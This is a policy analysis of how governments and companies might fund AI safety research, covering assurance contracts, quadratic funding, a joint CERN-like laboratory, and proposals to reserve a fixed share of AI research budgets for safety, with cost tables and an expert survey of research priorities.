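Requiring everyone to sign could encourage a country to hold out. Once four countries had signed, they would gain by going ahead without the fifth. If the fifth expected this, it could refuse to sign and wait for the others to rewrite the contract. One hostile or disorganised government could also block the whole programme.

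The contract can still fail, because no country has a strong reason to sign if it expects another to refuse. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser promise a bonus to everyone who signs if too few others do. With a bonus of $1 million, a country in the five-signature example gains by signing whatever it expects the others to do. If all five sign, the organiser pays nothing. A foundation could offer the bonus for much less than the cost of funding the research.

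Both arrangements should depend on a country's total alignment spending, because a government could otherwise offset its payment to the fund by cutting its national grants. Countries would therefore have to agree on what counts as alignment research.

### Quadratic funding

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout proposed that the government insure AI developers against catastrophes too large for private insurers and charge each developer a fee based on the risk it creates. The fees would pay for safety research through quadratic funding. Developers would contribute to the safety projects they found most useful, and the government would add to their contributions using a formula that rewards projects with many supporters.

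If contributors give a project c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives:

Total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Suppose four developers each give $1 million. The project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the government adds nothing, because a project that helps only one company isn't much of a public good.

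The formula can bring spending to the optimum. Let S be the sum of the square roots. If contributor i gives one more dollar, the project's total rises by S/√cᵢ dollars. A contributor with marginal benefit MBᵢ therefore keeps giving until:

MBᵢ × S/√cᵢ = 1, or MBᵢ = √cᵢ/S

The square roots add up to S, so the marginal benefits add up to 1. An extra dollar of research costs $1, so this meets Samuelson's condition. Each developer follows its own interest, but together they fund the amount of research that is best for the group. The result assumes that developers ignore how their gifts affect the fees they pay. It also counts only benefits to contributors, so the total would still be too low for the public unless someone paid on the public's behalf.

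A developer could cheat by secretly dividing a $4 million gift among four subsidiaries, which would turn it into $16 million. The government would need to know who owned each contributor and to stop developers from agreeing to support one another's favourite projects.

Applying the formula to countries has one advantage, since governments are harder to fake than companies, but most of the money would have to come from outside. Each country would contribute the square of its share of the benefit. In the earlier example with a global optimum of $100 billion, the country with 26% of the benefit would contribute about 7% of the total, and the country with 17% about 3%. Even with all the smaller countries' payments, the fund would need at least $80 billion from another source. A national government can fill such a gap by charging its AI companies fees, but no world authority can charge countries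 in the same way.

### A joint research institution

Larger proposals would create a shared laboratory as well as a shared budget. Ho and colleagues proposed one called the AI Safety Project. It would bring together researchers and engineers on the scale of international collaborations such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and give them computing power and access to advanced models.

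With a shared laboratory, researchers could run expensive experiments on large models that 60 separate grants couldn't support, and small countries could take part in work they couldn't afford alone. But governments could still free-ride unless membership brought benefits that outsiders didn't get. Reserving some computing time or jobs for members would help. Keeping the results for members would help more, but would turn the research from a public good into a club good.

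Ho and colleagues recognised that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build advanced AI, and that those companies might refuse it access to their models to protect trade secrets or security. Drawing researchers away would matter less if, as Irving thinks, alignment researchers inside companies face diminishing returns. The access problem now looks more serious because governments can restrict access too, as the dispute over AISI showed.

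There is also little agreement on what a "CERN for AI" should do. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found overlapping and competing descriptions and sorted them into five concepts. A government can't easily commit to a share of the cost before members agree on whether the institution will study safety, build powerful models or do both.

A joint laboratory that needs the most advanced models would depend heavily on the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Without American support, it might have to use downloadable models, which lag somewhat behind the best closed ones. Downloadable models would be good enough for much exploratory research, including work on model organisms of misalignment, so a group of willing countries could start with that research without waiting for American support.

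## Proposals to reserve a fixed share of AI research budgets for safety

A fixed-share rule would give safety research a set percentage of whatever a government or company spent on AI research, whereas a joint fund leaves each government to decide how much to pay. The best-known proposals set the share at one third.

### The proposals

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal (2023) reported on the first version that October, a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

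Tests for dangerous capabilities, work on bias, and defences against misuse of AI would also count towards the one-third share, so a funder could reach it while spending little on alignment.

The paper doesn't derive the figure of one third. It calls this share "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but if the other two thirds went to capabilities, they would get twice as much as safety. As evidence of neglect, the paper cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety.

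Scientists from China, the United States, Britain and elsewhere made a similar call in October 2023, at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In their statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development to safety. They also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". Six of the signatories also wrote the *Science* paper, so the two calls aren't independent.

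The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, repeated the call to reserve a third of AI research budgets for safety. The third, in Venice that September, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which focused on safety institutes, emergency preparedness and ways to verify safety claims.

Recent proposals mostly concern companies. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a legal minimum for the share of a developer's computing power that goes to published safety research or to safety non-profits. The minimum would start at about 5% and might later rise to 25%. In October, California state senator Josh Becker proposed a Frontier AI Safety Act, which would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and let independent reviewers verify it. KALW's *California lawmaker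 to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) didn't give the percentage.

In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent systems, over four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

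| Proposal | Share | Share of what | Who would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% | Computing power secured by that date | OpenAI | Voluntary pledge, reportedly broken |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 and May 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets | Major companies and public funders | Appeal |
| IDAIS, October 2023 and March 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets | Developers and governments | Appeal |
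| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | 5%, later perhaps 25% | All of a company's computing power | Leading American developers | Suggested law |
| Becker's bill, October 2026 | Not reported | Research | Major developers | State bill |

Only the appeals for a third ask governments to reserve part of their own budgets, and no government appears to have done so.

### How much money the rule would move

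To reserve a fixed share of AI research funding for safety, a legislature has to choose the budget, set the share and define safety research. A budget office can then add up the spending that already qualifies and tell agencies how much more they must spend.

The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* puts American federal funding for AI research and development at about $3.3 billion a year. The table applies three safety shares to that budget, as well as to a smaller and a larger budget. It assumes that the $5 billion for the Genesis Mission lasts five years.

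| Budget | 1% | 10% | 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission only ($1bn a year) | $10m | $100m | $330m |
| Federal AI research ($3.3bn) | $33m | $330m | $1,089m |
| Federal AI research plus the Pentagon's AI infrastructure request ($49.3bn) | $493m | $4,930m | $16,269m |

A rule reserving 10% of AI research budgets for safety could mean $100 million or nearly $5 billion, depending on which budget it applies to. That choice affects the amount more than whether the share is 10% or a third.

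The definition of safety determines how much of the money is new. The next table uses the $3.3 billion budget. Of its three figures for current spending, the $100 million for AI safety is the generous estimate from earlier, and the other two are guesses.

| What counts as safety | Current spending | New money at 1% | New money at 10% | New money at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | $20m | $13m | $310m | $1,069m |
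| AI safety research | $100m | None | $230m | $989m |
| Safety and ethical use, including privacy and fairness | $400m | None | None | $689m |

Under the broadest definition, the government could announce a 10% rule and change nothing.

The effect of a rule for companies also depends on whether safety's share is measured against all computing power or only the part used for research. In Gan's model, a developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers, so safety gets 9% of the computing power used for research. AI Futures Project eventually wants a split of 70% for customers, 25% for safety and 5% for capability. Safety would then get 83% of research computing, so this 25% rule would be much stricter than a rule that reserved a third of research budgets.

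### What a common share could do about free-riding

A country that adopts the rule alone might correct its own underspending, but it would still have no reason to pay for benefits abroad. In the middle case of the earlier calculation, the American national optimum was $1 billion a year and the global optimum was $3.85 billion. A third of the federal AI research budget is $1.1 billion, enough to reach the national optimum. Even the whole budget of $3.3 billion would fall short of the global optimum, and other governments might respond by spending less.

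A country has more reason to fund safety research if many countries adopt the same share and each can stop paying when others do. Suppose a country has 26% of the members' combined AI research budgets and gets 26% of the benefit of safety research. If the members raise the common share enough to cost this country $1, the others pay another $2.85. The country gets 26% of the benefit from the full $3.85, so it gains whenever an extra dollar of research is worth more than $1 to the world. It therefore wants the members to keep raising the share until they reach the global optimum.

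Countries will disagree about what share to reserve if their portions of the combined AI research budget don't match their portions of the benefit. If the United States had half the members' combined budget but received only 26% of the benefit, the other members would add one dollar for each dollar it spent. With logarithmic returns and a global optimum of $3.85 billion, it would want total spending of about $2 billion. A country with a small AI research budget and a lot to lose would want a much higher share reserved, since others would pay most of the cost.

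Even so, governments may find it easier to agree on one percentage than on a separate payment for each country. The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument for a common carbon price. In both cases, a country that asks others to accept a higher rate must accept it too.

A fixed-share rule would need a condition, as in an assurance contract, that it applies only while the countries with most of the AI research money comply. Otherwise a government could cut its own safety budget and still benefit from everyone else's. NATO's target of spending 2% of GDP on defence has no such condition. Three members met the target in 2014, when the allies pledged to move towards it, and more than 20 did by 2024. Most of them reached it only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so fear of Russia probably raised their spending more than the pledge did.

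### Two American set-asides

The US Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, reserved 3% to 5% of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social issues. James Watson, who first led the National Institutes of Health's part of the project, promised the money before Congress required it. A 1993 law required the institutes to spend at least 5% of their project budget on this research.

The money turned a small subject into an established field. Its researchers studied genetic discrimination, among other things, and in 2008 Congress banned it in employment and health insurance. It is unclear how much the research contributed to that law. Critics complained that the programme produced many academic studies but had no reliable way to turn them into policy. Alignment researchers could have the same trouble if developers ignored their methods.

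Since 1982, the Small Business Innovation Research programme has required US federal agencies with large budgets for outside research to reserve part of the money for small companies. Congress set the share at 0.2% initially and had raised it to 3.2% by fiscal 2017. The programme's authority lapsed at the end of September 2025 because Congress hadn't agreed on an extension, so even a long-established set-aside depends on legislators to renew it.

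Economists disagree about how much research the programme adds. Josh Lerner found in 1999 that companies that won awards grew faster than similar companies over a decade, but only in areas with plenty of venture capital. Scott Wallsten found in 2000 that the grants replaced companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. Sabrina Howell's 2017 study is more convincing because it compared Department of Energy applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. It found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital.

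These programmes suggest that a legislature can protect a share of research money for decades. But their rules were easier to apply than a safety rule would be. An official can count a company's employees, and can usually tell a study of genetic privacy from work on sequencing DNA, but would find it much harder to separate alignment research from capability research.

### Relabelling

An agency or company could comply by relabeling existing work as "safety". For example, a developer could meet much of its quota by counting the training on human feedback that it already does to sell its products.

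AI Futures Project would discourage developers from spending their safety quotas on capability research by requiring them to publish the work. A developer that did so anyway would pay the full cost of the research and share the results with its competitors. Auditors would check that the company had published its results and code, not whether each experiment was really about safety. The company could withhold some details, such as code that would reveal a model's design.

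Publication also turns the results into a public good. But if the rules are too strict, companies may keep their best models and methods out of the experiments to avoid exposing them, which would make the research less useful.

The group suggests starting at 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability. In its modelling, the group assumes that when 25% of computing power goes to safety research, capability advances as if it had received another 5%. Capability research would directly receive only 5%, so the spillover would double its effective share.

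Publication would do less to stop governments from relabelling capability research as safety work. A university loses no trade secret by publishing a capability paper, and the agency that funded it loses nothing by presenting the grant as safety work. A government would probably need independent reviewers to classify a sample of its grants using a narrow definition of safety research.

### Whether researchers could use the money

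A sudden increase in safety funding might exceed what the field can use. At the Alignment Project's average grant of about $600,000, 1% of the federal AI research budget would fund 55 grants a year, 10% would fund 550, and one-third would fund about 1,800. The project shortlisted only about 100 proposals.

Governments would also have to compete with companies for staff. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers who could evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them.

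*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what more money could achieve. It invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of the respondents came from universities and most of the others from industry or non-profits. Each rated only the areas they knew, about five of the 105 on average.

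Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5 to say how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

- Importance: solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The survey ranked areas by multiplying the two average scores, leaving out 29 areas with too few ratings. The table shows the top five and four others.

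| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| 5 | Testing cyberattack skills | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
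| 6 | Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Below 15 | Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Below 15 | Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

The exact order means little because three people can decide first place. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have favoured their own subjects, which can't be checked because the survey was anonymous. The broader pattern is more useful, as respondents preferred testing and monitoring to theory. They gave low scores to research on how optimisers work, which is close to the subject of the Alignment Project's grant to Stanford. All the areas concerned with interactions between AI systems ranked in the top 30, which supports the earlier suggestion that governments should fund multi-agent safety.

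Giving each of the top 15 areas the $10 million in the survey question, spread over two years, would cost $75 million a year. Funding all 105 areas would cost $525 million a year, less than half of what a one-third rule would set aside from the federal AI research budget. This suggests that the United States could soon use more than 1% of that budget well, but that an immediate jump to a third would be hard to justify. The $525 million is not an upper limit, because the survey asked only about the next $10 million for each area, and some areas need much more. The survey report recommends larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for several security problems that scored high on importance but low on tractability.

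A lack of money is also partly responsible for the shortage of researchers. Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five said the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top researchers. A government could raise the share reserved for safety over several years and spend much of the early money on training and computing power. It could also offer prizes or promise to buy a successful method, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. It would pay this money only for results, so a lack of good researchers wouldn't lead to many weak grants.

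### Whether safety spending should follow capability spending

The right amount to spend on safety depends on the size of the danger and on what another dollar of research would achieve. The cost of capability research is only loosely related to either. If the price of chips doubled, a government might spend more on the same experiments, and a fixed share would raise its safety budget even though the danger hadn't changed.

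Public budgets can also shrink while private AI development speeds up. IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026) reports figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. After inflation, its members' government research budgets fell 2.7% in 2025, and the American budget fell 7.8%. In the first half of 2026, research spending by the largest software and computer services companies was 23% higher than a year before. If federal AI research funding had fallen by the same 7.8% as the whole American research budget, a 10% share for safety would have dropped from $330 million to $304 million.

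The timing of the spending may also be wrong. Gan models a single developer on its way to AI that outperforms top human experts, and finds that safety research should get the most computing power, relative to customers, near the start, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger for the rest of the period. In an example with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a plan of this kind cuts the chance to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, so the example is more useful for judging timing than for estimating the real danger. Gan's finding conflicts with the plan to start at 5% and raise the share over time, which gives regulators time to catch relabelling but delays the research.

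Gan's model also gives some support to fixed shares. In the model, a developer that chose a constant share before knowing how well safety research works did almost as well as one that chose it afterwards. This did not hold when safety research also advanced capability, which is likely for much alignment work.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes acting only when automated AI research passes a defined threshold of danger. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from the risky work into safety research or wider use of existing AI. This approach ties the response to the danger more closely than a fixed share does. But regulators would have to measure the danger correctly, and researchers can't learn a new field in the weeks after a threshold is crossed.

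A fixed share is easier to defend as a minimum than as an estimate of the right amount. Legislators could set a modest percentage, add a cash floor so that cuts to general research didn't reduce safety funding, and review both as the field grew. Five percent of the current US federal AI research budget would be $165 million a year, more than twice the $75 million a year needed to give each of the survey's 15 top-ranked areas $10 million over two years.
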